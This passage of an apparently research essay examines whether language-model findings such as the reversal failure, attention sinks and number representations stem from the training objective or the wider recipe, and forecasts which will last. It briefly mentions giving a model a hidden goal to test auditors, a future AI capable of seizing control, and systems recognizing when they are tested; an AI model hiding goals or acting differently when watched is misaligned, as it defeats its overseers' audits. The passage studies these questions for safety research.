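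Lewontin warned against the common argument that effects can be added together because the measured interaction is small. A study over a limited range, he said, usually underestimates the interaction across the full range. Even a figure as high as 88% leaves room for the effect of one factor to depend strongly on another. In a hypothetical seven-by-seven grid, six recipes have ingredient T, four corpora have ingredient B, and a behaviour appears only when both are present. Adding the separate effects explains exactly 88% of the variance in this grid too, but for the one recipe without T, the sum predicts a score of 0.37 on the four B corpora, where the true score is 0. A score averaged over ten benchmarks is unlikely to depend on such a sharp condition, but additive effects can fit a grid well and still fail badly for an unusual recipe.

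The savings in computing power look less additive than the scores. If the two improvements saved computing power independently, their factors would multiply to about 44. The researchers estimated a combined factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. Even the upper end of their margin of error gives only about 20. The factors depend on the performance level used to compare the models, which may explain part of the gap. But if all three figures have the same starting point, the new recipe saved much less computing power once the data had improved.

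The experiment was also very small. Its largest models used about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and the grid used about a third of that. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs used about 2,000 times as many operations as the largest models here. The researchers think the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make large runs possible, which small runs can't show. They also suspect careful filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity. If either is right, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 would change with scale.

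The researchers trained each combination in the grid only once, and other benchmarks, such as coding tests, would probably favour different data. Most of the corpora were selected from the same web crawl, so the data varied less than the dates suggest. There was also at least one sign that a recipe and a corpus interacted, since the researchers' version of GPT-3 became unstable when they trained it on the Pile.

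Finally, every model used the same tokenizer and was trained by next-token prediction, so the experiment can't measure how much either of them matters.

A total for "the recipe" also combines many separate changes, including new optimizers, position encodings and normalization. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between the effect of a variety or a location and the measurable factors behind it. We can know that one variety of wheat does better without knowing which gene is responsible. Similarly, a developer can't tell from the factor of 3.7 which changes to keep.

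### Effects against a stated background

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees with Lewontin that shares of variance are a poor measure of causes, but he thinks we can still say how strong a cause is. He defines the strength of a cause as

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W),$$

where $E$ is the level of the effect, $C_1$ is the actual state of the cause, $C_0$ is the alternative we compare it with, and $W$ is everything else, held fixed. The answer can change with either $C_0$ or $W$, so no cause has a single strength.

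Northcott's example is a field of plants in which three breeds and three fertilizers are equally common, and the effects of breed and fertilizer add up. An analysis of variance gives fertilizer 36 times as much weight as breed, but a farmer with a limited budget might still do better to change the breed. In his figures, switching every plant to the best breed raises the average height by 5 units, while giving the expensive fertilizer to 40% of the plants instead of a third raises it by only 3. If the farmer could afford that fertilizer for half the plants, the gain would be 7.5 units and fertilizer would be the better choice. So even when causes don't interact, we can't say which matters more until we know which changes are available.

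Northcott also argues that we can sometimes divide responsibility for a single result. In his figures, a plant of the best breed with the expensive fertilizer is 85 units tall. It would be 5 units shorter if it were of the normal breed, and 30 units shorter with the average fertilizer. So for that one plant, the fertilizer mattered more than the breed, relative to those two alternatives. The bricks and mortar seem impossible to compare because we imagine the wall without any bricks or without any mortar, and in either case there would be no wall. People who argue that neither the loss function nor the text can have any effect without the other are likewise comparing each with its complete absence, but a developer chooses between one text and another, or one objective and another.

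The objective therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of a finding across all models. We can still measure how much a particular change of objective alters the finding for a given architecture, corpus and scale. That measurement is useful for a new model only if the effect also holds there.

In *Causation in Biology* (2009), the philosopher James Woodward calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. In the earlier *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, he writes that a closely related property, invariance, comes in degrees and that a relationship can have it despite exceptions. The important question is whether the relationship holds under the relevant changes, which for someone studying language models are the changes that developers might plausibly make.

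By this standard, the effect of a teacher model that favors cats on its student is quite unstable. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers often train in place of the whole network, and on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, they trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using an opening line that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same line, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's standard opening line, it did so in only 0.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues report that the transfer disappears when they train all the weights, although Tang and colleagues found it under those conditions in a small Pythia model.

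The link between repetition and in-context learning is more stable, at least for networks that could memorize the answers instead. Judging by the best runs, it held in twelve of the thirteen architectures that Lee and colleagues tested. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) also found that more repetition in the training sequences improved in-context learning.

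The reversal failure is an intermediate case. Left-to-right training on facts stated in one order has produced it in models of many sizes and from several developers. But developers could easily add reversed text to the training data, as Golovneva and colleagues did, whereas Wang and Sun's single embeddings are not yet practical for ordinary text. A change of data is therefore more likely than a redesign of that kind to remove this effect of left-to-right training.

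## Proposals for a finer list of roots

To measure the effect of one ingredient, a researcher has to hold the others fixed, and so needs a list of them. The division into objective and recipe helps little, because it groups together everything except the objective. Several researchers have drawn up longer lists, though mostly not to predict which findings will last.

### Task, distribution and architecture

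McCoy and colleagues took their list from the psychologist John Anderson. He argued in 1990 that three things define the problem a mind has to solve: its goal, the environment where it pursues that goal, and its computational limits. For a language model, these become the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. McCoy and colleagues use the list to work out where a model is likely to have trouble.

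They name eleven effects altogether. In their review of earlier research, they place six of them under a single component:

| Component | Effects placed there |
| --- | --- |
| Training task | Difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning; inability to revise text already written |
| Training distribution | Social biases and misleading shortcuts; memorization of passages that happen to recur |
| Architecture | Sensitivity to tokenization; difficulty combining familiar parts in new ways |

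Memorization is the most convincing case. The training collection WikiText-103 contains 159 Wikipedia articles about the Boat Race, each covering one year's rowing contest between Oxford and Cambridge, and some sentences recur word for word across them. Models trained on this collection tend to write about the race unprompted, and these articles are the only apparent cause.

The inability to revise text is a less certain case. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve a puzzle about the price of a pen and give its answer before its reasoning, it answered $1.25. When they asked for the reasoning first, it gave the correct answer, $0.25. They attribute such errors to the training task, but next-token training doesn't require a developer to keep every token the model produces. Software could let the model go back and replace words without any change to its training. The method of generating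 text is therefore also a root that the list omits.

They don't attribute the effects of probability, their main subject, to any single component on the list. They argue that a neural network is a statistical system, and that the task and the text determine which statistics it is sensitive to. This explanation uses all three components, so here the list supplies the premises of an argument instead of sorting the effects by origin.

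The list leaves out the optimizer and counts the tokenizer as part of the architecture. McCoy and colleagues leave instruction tuning, a form of post-training, for future work. They treat scale as a check on their results, noting that GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on almost every task but showed the same pattern of difficulty.

### Lists from neuroscience

In 2019, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues proposed explaining the brain through the three components that the designer of an artificial network specifies: objective functions, learning rules and architectures. Their list omits data. This makes some sense for brains, since an animal's surroundings are not part of its brain, but less for language models, because developers choose the training text as deliberately as the architecture.

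*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Richards co-authored, does include data. It describes how researchers choose an architecture, datasets, one or more objectives and a learning rule, and test hypotheses about the brain by building networks that differ in these choices. It reports that the datasets, objectives and learning rule strongly affect a network's behaviour and internal states. "Learning rule" covers roughly what language-model researchers call the optimizer, including its learning rate and schedule. The list has no tokenizer, because networks that take in images or sounds don't need one.

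*Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, uses the same four items. It cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. The paper takes this as confirmation that design has several independent dimensions, but the result could also mean the opposite, that architecture and objective matter little here compared with something the networks share.

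### The working list of recent experiments

Researchers who change one factor at a time imply a list of roots, even if they don't set out to propose one. In their study of numbers, Fu and colleagues varied the data, tokenizer, architecture and optimizer. The objective is missing from their list because they trained all their language models to predict the next token.

An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of a Transformer's attention despite carrying little meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) examined how optimization, data distribution, loss function and architecture affect attention sinks, and found that the sink's position depends closely on the loss function and the data.

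*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) isolated the objective more strictly by training the same eight-layer network on the same data, with the loss covering either every position or only the position of the final answer. The first token received 31.6% of attention with the full loss and 4.9% with the restricted loss. The three runs with the full loss ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, while those with the restricted loss were all near 5%.

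The paper concludes that the objective creates the sink. Undertraining could also explain the result, because the restricted loss gives the network far fewer predictions to learn from, and the 2024 study found that sinks appear only after effective training on enough data. However, both versions retrieved answers about equally well (32.0% and 33.3%), which makes this explanation less likely.

If we combine these lists and add scale and later training, we get eight items: loss function, prediction task, data, tokenizer, architecture, optimizer, scale and later training. A ninth, initial weights, comes from a proposal about interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, wants to know when a mechanism found in one model will also exist in another. He identifies a model by its architecture,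 initial weights and training data. Initial weights belong on the list because the transfer of a preference through lists of numbers depends heavily on them. Trott's definition omits the objective, although he argues that some mechanisms should be common because they help predict the next token.

Even the list of nine items could be divided further. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, separates the tokenizer's algorithm from the way it prepares text and from the text it learns its vocabulary from. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) separates the quantity that a tokenizer is meant to optimize from the procedure that searches for a good vocabulary. The search matters because developers have to settle for approximations in practice. *TREX* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best tokenization is NP-complete. Since a tokenizer has its own objective and data, one could ask whether these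 can be separated, as researchers do for language models.

A longer list also makes it easier to keep a favourite explanation after a prediction fails. Doerig and colleagues cite the physicist Pierre Duhem's argument that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong. McCoy and colleagues, for example, explained two unexpected cipher scores by changing their assumption about the training text. With nine ingredients, there are many more assumptions to change.

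### Classifying findings by what they survive

One way around this problem is to stop naming roots and record which changes a finding survives. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is a good example. It studies how predictions change during training, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models cover three architectures (Transformer, Mamba and RWKV, a modern recurrent design) and two collections of training text.

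All the models went through similar phases. Their predictions first resembled the overall frequency of each word, then the frequency of word pairs, then that of longer and longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models on the same text in the same order, with three architectures and six random seeds. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these 18 models gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

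Someone who plans to replace a Transformer with Mamba can use this result as direct evidence that the phases will remain, without deciding whether they "come from" the objective. The range is also easy to update, since each new experiment adds a change to the record.

But the record covers only the changes people have tried. Every model in the study predicted text from left to right, and every test word was a single token in all of them, so the study provides little evidence about prediction order or tokenizers. Michaelov and colleagues do cite an earlier finding that BERT, which fills in hidden words, was more likely to predict "pilot" when "airplane" was placed before "I want to become a [MASK]", so sensitivity to related words, at least, is not unique to next-token prediction.

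Attention sinks show that a long record of surviving changes can overstate how robust a feature is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) lists reports of sinks across model families, datasets, hyperparameters and several ways of encoding position, yet restricting the loss to one position cut them to less than a sixth of their usual level. Wide survival also doesn't imply a single mechanism. The same paper warns that a remedy may have to be specific to one architecture, so a developer who knew only the range of survival would not know what to fix.

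The range also depends on how we describe the finding. Michaelov and colleagues compared each model with word counts from its own training text. Described relative to those counts, the phases stay the same when the text changes, though the particular words a model favours would differ. Trott makes a similar point about mechanisms, which can correspond between models in their function, timing in training, position in the network, links to other parts, or geometry. He examined attention heads that focus on the preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia with nine random seeds each. The heads consistently appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network varied a good deal.

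The other drawback is the amount of compute required. With nine ingredients and two settings for each, changing one at a time takes ten training runs, but testing every combination takes $2^9 = 512$. Each run by Tice and colleagues took 20,000 chip-hours, so at that rate ten runs would take 200,000 chip-hours and 512 would take about 10 million. Changing one ingredient at a time misses interactions, such as the one between masked prediction and position encoding. Trott adds that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers built them for particular commercial or research purposes.

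### Three tests for a list

A list of roots is useful only if researchers can change its items separately. *TokEval* comes close for the tokenizer by training models that share their architecture, data and settings. But some overlap is hard to avoid. In a network that represents each token with 1,024 values, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens adds about 98 million weights, which also changes the scale. The prediction task also overlaps with the attention pattern, and scale overlaps with data, since training on more text usually means training on different text.

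Each item also needs a definite level of detail. "Data" may mean text written by people, one crawl of the web, or the habits of people who post on puzzle forums. In Fu and colleagues' work on addition, for example, networks trained to add in base 10 had readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, those trained in base 15 had them for 3, 5 and 15, and those trained in base 16 had none. The root in these networks is the numeral system, which is far more specific than "data" but far more general than any one set of sums. A new crawl would not change it, since nearly everyone writes numbers in base 10.

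Finally, a list should record how the roots combine. In small networks that predict from left to right, the failure on reversed facts needs several conditions at once:

$$\text{failure} = \text{left-to-right prediction} \;\land\; \text{facts in one order} \;\land\; \text{names of several tokens}.$$

Removing any one of them can remove the failure, so each is a root. Readable last digits work differently. Fu and colleagues found two routes to them, ordinary text and addition problems whose numbers span several tokens. Given a suitable network, either is enough:

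$$\text{readable digits} = \text{ordinary text} \;\lor\; \text{multi-token addition}.$$

This exposes a weakness in the definition of a root, which is based on one change at a time. If a corpus contains plenty of both kinds of material, removing either one might leave the digits readable, so neither would count as a root, even though removing both would make them unreadable. Listing the two as alternatives avoids this mistake.

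### The test findings, sorted

The table below classifies the five test findings under both schemes, with periodic numbers split into two entries. The second column gives the usual classification under the two-way division, and the last two columns use the nine-item list.

| Finding | Two-way division | Roots shown by experiment | Roots that are still a guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed facts | Objective | Prediction task; data (order of facts); tokenizer (names of several tokens); architecture (position encoding, in masked networks) | Position encoding in large models |
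| Probable answers | Objective | None | Loss function and data; later training, which seems to weaken the effect |
| Rare facts | Objective | None, but a proof links errors to the loss function and to facts that occur once in the data | Later training, if scoring rewards guesses |
| Periodic numbers: spikes | Recipe | None | Data (how common each number is) |
| Periodic numbers: readable last digits | Recipe | Data; architecture; optimizer (strength only); tokenizer (in addition) | Prediction task |
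| Documents about AI | Recipe | Data, with one run per condition | Prediction task; scale; later training |

Some of the usual placings are open to dispute even without a finer list of roots. Fu and colleagues note that many researchers have read periodic number features as evidence of what models learn through next-token prediction, which would put them under the objective. Older word embeddings also show the spikes, which counts against that reading. The evidence on readable digits is less clear. Word2vec, which learns from neighbouring words, reached a κ of only 29.3 on the last digit, against 85.4 for the best Transformer trained on the same amount of text. But it also differs from a Transformer in nearly every other respect, so the gap doesn't show how much the prediction task contributes.

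The longer list separates two findings that the two-way division groups together. It puts the failure on reversed facts under the prediction task, because masked prediction can remove it, and errors about rare facts under the loss function, because masked prediction is not expected to remove them.

Of the three findings usually placed under the objective, only the reversal failure has controlled experiments behind it. For the finding about probable answers, a fairly small experiment could test the guess that data is a root. Researchers could train two networks on the same cipher examples, add different ordinary text so that sentences common in one corpus were rare in the other, and have both decode the same messages. If each network did better on the sentences common in its own corpus, the data would be a root. Repeating the test with masked prediction would show whether the effect also depends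 on the prediction task.

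## Forecasting which findings will last

To forecast whether a finding will last, a forecaster needs to know which ingredients it depends on, such as the objective or the data. For each ingredient, the forecaster also has to estimate how likely developers are to change it by a given date, and how likely the finding is to disappear if they do. Developers' recent reports help with the first estimate, and experiments like those on reversed facts help with the second.

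### From roots to a probability

In a hypothetical example, a researcher attributes a finding to the objective alone. She thinks there is a 20% chance that widely used models will have a different objective in three years, and a 90% chance that the finding will disappear if they do. The finding then has an 18% chance of disappearing, and so an 82% chance of surviving.

Her colleague agrees about the objective but thinks the finding also depends on the tokenizer and the architecture. He gives the tokenizer a 50% chance of changing, and the finding a 30% chance of disappearing if it does. For the architecture, his figures are 60% and 50%. If the finding needs all three roots, it survives with probability

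$$(1-0.2\cdot 0.9)\,(1-0.5\cdot 0.3)\,(1-0.6\cdot 0.5) = 0.82\cdot 0.85\cdot 0.70 \approx 0.49.$$

The two researchers agree on every number they both use, yet one expects the finding to last and the other gives it even odds.

More roots can also make a finding safer, if each one is sufficient to produce it. Ordinary text and multi-token addition, for example, each seem sufficient to make last digits readable. If the objective and the tokenizer were each sufficient for a finding, it would disappear only if both stopped producing it, so it would survive with probability $1 - 0.18\cdot 0.15 \approx 0.97$.

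These formulas assume that ingredients change independently, but developers often change several together. Joint changes make a finding more likely to survive if it needs all its roots, and less likely if it needs only one. Suppose a finding has two roots, each with a 50% chance of changing and, if it changes, a 60% chance that it stops supporting the finding. If the finding needs both roots, it survives with probability 0.49 when they change independently and 0.58 when they always change together. If either root is enough, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.82.

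The formulas also assume that the effect of one change doesn't depend on the others. This assumption fails for Jeon and colleagues' small networks, where fixing the reversal failure took both masked prediction and a suitable position encoding. A forecaster who had tested only one change at a time would give the failure a 100% chance of surviving. If each change had an independent 30% chance of happening, the true chance would be 91%.

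### Changes to the prediction task

The most detailed public accounts of large-model training come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. We know much less about recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so any record of how training has changed is incomplete.

Developers have added to next-token prediction more often than they have replaced it. In multi-token prediction, extra output modules predict tokens further ahead, and training lowers a weighted sum of the losses. In the notation of *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), the weight is $\lambda_{\text{MTP}}$, so in outline

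$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_{\text{MTP}}\,L_{\text{later tokens}}.$$

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) attributes multi-token prediction to a concern that ordinary training limits how far ahead a model can plan, and notes that the extra predictions can also speed up generation. DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 use the method, and *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo does too.

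DeepSeek kept multi-token prediction unchanged in its next generation of models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the developers then dropped it from the main pretraining run of a later model and trained a separate module for fast generation afterwards. The evidence that multi-token prediction changes what models learn is mixed. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, compared it with next-token prediction on 60 billion tokens of English web text. Multi-token prediction did better on tasks that needed factual recall or several steps of reasoning, while next-token prediction did better on others, including ARC-Easy. The developers concluded that next-token prediction was more stable and efficient for small models with limited data.

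Whether the objective will change is too vague a question to forecast. DeepSeek changed its objective and then changed it back, but neither step should affect how well a model recalls facts in the reverse of the order in which they were written, because a model that predicts several tokens ahead still never has to predict earlier text from later text.

Diffusion models make the change that matters for reversed facts, and they are now sold commercially. *Dream 7B* (2025) traces their development from the scale of GPT-2 to LLaDA, an 8-billion-weight model that was competitive with a Llama 3 model of the same size. Bie, Cao and colleagues scaled the approach to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0* (2025). The startup Inception sells a series of diffusion models called Mercury. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception claims that dozens of enterprises use its previous model in production, but it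 compares the new one with other developers' cheaper models, not their best. It makes the same kind of comparison for the next model, Mercury 3. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* reports that the model beats three light, fast rivals on agent tasks, and cautions that the figures are Inception's own.

Google has been more tentative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page calls that model experimental. In *DiffusionGemma*, Flennerhag also calls the newer open model DiffusionGemma experimental and writes that Google's left-to-right Gemma 4 models remain the standard for high-quality output. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, DiffusionGemma runs about three and a half times as fast as a Gemma 4 model of the same size but scores lower on every quality test Google published.

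Diffusion has found customers who care most about speed, but there is no public sign that it is about to replace left-to-right prediction in the most capable models. Diffusion could still catch up. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a diffusion model with 10 billion weights matched the scaling trend of an earlier left-to-right DeepSeek model, although it warns that losses are hard to compare across datasets and tokenizers.

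Other researchers want to bring reinforcement learning into pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and earns a reward of one if the prediction is right and zero otherwise. *RLP* (2025) uses a finer reward,

$$r = \ln q(\text{next token}\mid\text{context, reasoning}) - \ln q(\text{next token}\mid\text{context}),$$

so reasoning that raises the probability of the correct token from 20% to 40% earns 0.69. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) asks for the next segment of text instead of the next token. All three methods remain research proposals as far as the public record shows, and DeepSeek's developers still place reinforcement learning after pretraining. All three also keep the left-to-right order, so they are more likely to change how models reason than what they can recall in reverse.

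### Changes to the rest of the recipe

The optimizer has already changed in several large models. DeepSeek adopted Muon with V4. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports using Muon for most weight matrices while keeping AdamW for the embeddings and a few other parts. According to Kimi, K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, was trained with a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately.

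Architecture has changed as much. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three out of four layers replace attention with Gated DeltaNet, one of the running-state designs in Fu and colleagues' study of numbers. In the Qwen team's tests on models with 25 billion weights, the hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for a version with attention in every layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams independently settled on the three-to-one ratio. K3 also has a running-state component. DeepSeek kept attention in every layer but compressed what each layer stores. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two kinds of hybrid in leading models, both of which retain some form of attention.

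Data change with every release. DeepSeek trained V4 on about 33 trillion tokens. It trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion and included images from the start of pretraining. Its developers describe the model's later training as algorithmically standard. The important changes were in the data, which automated pipelines generated on a large scale. Model-written material therefore has a growing role, at least in later training.

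The tokenizer seems to have changed least. Researchers have built models that read raw bytes, but DeepSeek and Qwen still measure their training text in tokens, and the study of the Kronecker delta rule tested its new architecture with the tokenizer from Llama 2, a 2023 model. The closest thing to a change is a large table of extra embeddings for short token sequences, which has 51 billion weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion in a similar memory.

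These tables could help with reversed facts because they can give a two- or three-token name its own entry. Wang and Sun's memory layer did something similar, but their standard Transformer still failed with that layer added, so the tables alone probably won't fix the problem.

Scale has grown, though not in every model. The largest DeepSeek model grew from 671 billion weights in V3 to 1.6 trillion in V4. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, but by the usual estimate its pretraining took over 400 times as many operations as each of Tice and colleagues' runs. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by contrast, used about a ninth of the computing its predecessor did, yet beat it on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the rest.

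### Estimating what a change will do

Developers' own measurements are a poor guide to whether a finding will last, because they mostly track loss and benchmark scores. Gains in one don't always match gains in the other. When the Qwen team widened the path that carries information between layers, the loss fell by 0.021 and the average score rose by 1.6 points. Letting the network adjust how it used that path lowered the loss by only another 0.002 but raised the score by another 2.0 points.

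Some effects also appear only after post-training. Removing position encoding from Qwen's attention layers made little difference during pretraining, but after post-training, the model without it was much more likely to keep writing without ever stopping. Checking only the pretrained model would have missed this problem, so small pretrained networks may be a poor guide to how finished products behave.

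Measuring a finding again after the architecture or optimizer changes gives better evidence of whether it will last. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) does this for massive activations, a few internal values far larger than the rest, which researchers had already found in ordinary Transformers. Fu and colleagues' networks include two of the big changes of 2026, the switches to the Muon optimizer and to Gated DeltaNet, and the last digits of numbers were still readable after both.

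### Forecasts for the test findings

The table gives forecasts of whether each finding will still hold for the most widely used language models at the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgements based on the evidence so far. The last column lists the change most likely to make each finding no longer true.

| Finding | Two-way division | Nine-item list | Main threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
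| Reversed facts | Should last | 80% | Text that states facts in both orders |
| Probable answers, without written reasoning | Should last | 90% | Much more practice on rare cases |
| Probable answers, with written reasoning | Should last | 40% | Later training |
| Errors on rare facts, pretrained models | Should last | 95% | A loss that doesn't reward matching the text |
| Errors on rare facts, released chatbots | Should last | 70% | Scoring that rewards admitting ignorance |
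| Periodic numbers: spikes | May not last | 95% | Text without the usual number frequencies |
| Periodic numbers: readable last digits | May not last | 90% | A new tokenizer |
| Documents about AI, similar questions | May not last | 85% | Stronger later training |
| Documents about AI, agent tasks | May not last | 20% | Later training, which already outweighs them |

The figure for reversed facts depends on three changes that could remove the failure. There may be a 10% chance that the main models will learn by masked prediction, and a 60% chance that this would remove the failure in practice, since the gains on natural text have been small so far. Developers who already generate data automatically could easily have a model restate common facts in both orders, which might have a 25% chance of happening on a large scale and a 60% chance of working. Separate representations for names might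 have a 5% chance of being adopted and a 50% chance of working. Multiplying the chances that each change does not remove the failure gives 0.94 × 0.85 × 0.975, or about 78%, compared with 94% if the objective were treated as the only cause.

The two schemes differ most on the periodic features that models use to represent numbers. A researcher who classifies these features as "recipe" would expect them to be fragile, although they have already appeared under several architectures and two optimizers. They seem to come mainly from the way people write numbers, which no developer is trying to change. A new tokenizer could make them harder to check for, however. If a model read one digit at a time, it would have no single embedding for 742, and researchers would have to look for a representation of the last digit deeper in the network.

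The nine-item list also includes later training, which could weaken the effects of probability in reasoning models even if every developer still pretrains on next-token prediction. This has already partly happened with o1.

Other lists omit some of these threats. McCoy and colleagues' three components leave out the optimizer, which matters little here because the switch to Muon has had modest effects on the findings that researchers have checked. They also leave out later training, which matters much more because it is the main threat in several rows of the table. The 2019 list from neuroscience omits data, so it could not support a useful forecast for the spikes or for documents about AI.

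### Human text and new kinds of learner

Someone who thinks that data matter most would forecast, more simply, that findings will last as long as models learn from human text. The phases that Michaelov and colleagues found in Transformer, Mamba and RWKV models support this, and so does the small effect of architecture on loss-to-loss curves. On this view, a switch to diffusion or to running-state layers should change the findings less than a large increase in model-written text would. Spikes should persist through almost any redesign, while the effect of documents about AI should shift as people write more about AI.

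The rival forecast is that new kinds of learner will generalize differently even from the same text. It relies on cases where training does not determine the answer, such as the strings of a's and b's, and on exceptions like the LSTM, which had the spikes but not the readable digits. The two forecasts differ mainly about unusual situations, which alignment researchers care about most.

The conflict matters in practice if the first AI system capable of seizing control differs greatly from today's language models. For example, it might store most of what it learns in a memory bank instead of its weights, or learn to pursue goals before it has a broad understanding of the world.

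Methods could carry over to a new kind of system even if findings don't. Tests that look only at behaviour will run on any system that can take them. If a researcher has worked out how to give a model a hidden goal and check whether auditors discover it, she can repeat the experiment on the new system. Some tools for looking inside networks may transfer too. Many of them explain a network through the few components that are active at any moment, and any general system should also use only a few at a time, because no single task needs everything it knows. Language models will probably also help to build and monitor their successors, so making them trustworthy would be useful whatever comes next.

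There are good objections to this. Research on written reasoning is useless for a system that doesn't write its reasoning down. More seriously, a test can still run on a new system but no longer measure the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about how a different system treats its users. The new system might also be better at recognizing when it is being tested. And better-aligned language models could speed up work on dangerous successors as well as on safe ones.

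The hope that results as well as methods will transfer depends largely on the hypothesis that systems trained on the same world develop similar internal representations. Evidence from how models represent numbers only partly supports this hypothesis. Published models share the spikes but differ widely in how easily some remainders can be read from their representations, so similarity in one respect is weak evidence of similarity in another.

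The case for forecasting is stronger for methods than for findings. A researcher who can repeat an experiment in a week loses little if the original finding fails to carry over. But when a remedy would take years to develop, the probability that it will last should influence whether anyone starts.

It may also be a mistake to forecast a single moment when something replaces language models. Engineers can add new kinds of layer to a Transformer and later remove some of the old ones, as the hybrids show. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still has attention in a quarter of its layers, and it isn't obvious whether it counts as a Transformer. Forecasts about particular ingredients avoid this problem.

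### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts like these are worth little unless researchers register them before seeing the results. A useful registration would name the finding, how it is measured, the ingredient expected to change, a deadline and two probabilities. It would also define what counts as disappearing, so that a forecaster couldn't rescue a failed prediction by redefining the finding. For example, reversed facts might count as having disappeared as a finding if a model answers reversed questions at least half as often as forward ones.

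Researchers can already register studies of language models. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents, registered its choice of models with the Open Science Framework, a public archive. It also explains that open weights make replication easier because researchers can keep a copy of the model and rerun it indefinitely, whereas a company may alter a model it hosts.

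Successive releases are poor tests of a finding because developers change too much at once. Between V4 and V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek changed the objective, the architecture, the data and the scale. Developers' internal comparisons are much better tests. For example, the Qwen team gave three 25-billion-weight models the same amount of training but varied what most of their layers did. If developers released sets like this, other researchers could use them to check dozens of findings without training anything from scratch.

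Researchers could run a rougher test today with DiffusionGemma and the Gemma 4 model of the same size. They could register their predictions, then fine-tune both models on invented facts stated in one order, as Jeon and colleagues did with other models. On the objective account, DiffusionGemma should have a large advantage. A small advantage would be harder to interpret, because DiffusionGemma builds on the Gemma 4 family and may have inherited a left-to-right bias, as Dream perhaps did from its predecessor.

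Such predictions are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where survival counts as 1 and disappearance as 0. Lower scores are better. In the invented example, the researcher who said 0.82 scores 0.03 if the finding survives and 0.67 if it disappears. Her colleague, who said 0.49, scores 0.26 and 0.24 respectively. We can't tell from one outcome who reasons better. Suppose they disagreed in the same way about many independent findings and his figure was right. His average score would be better by 0.11 in the long run, but the gap on a single finding has a standard deviation of about 0.33. His expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 40 findings. Five test findings are therefore far too few, and researchers would have to register predictions for several dozen before the next change of ingredient.
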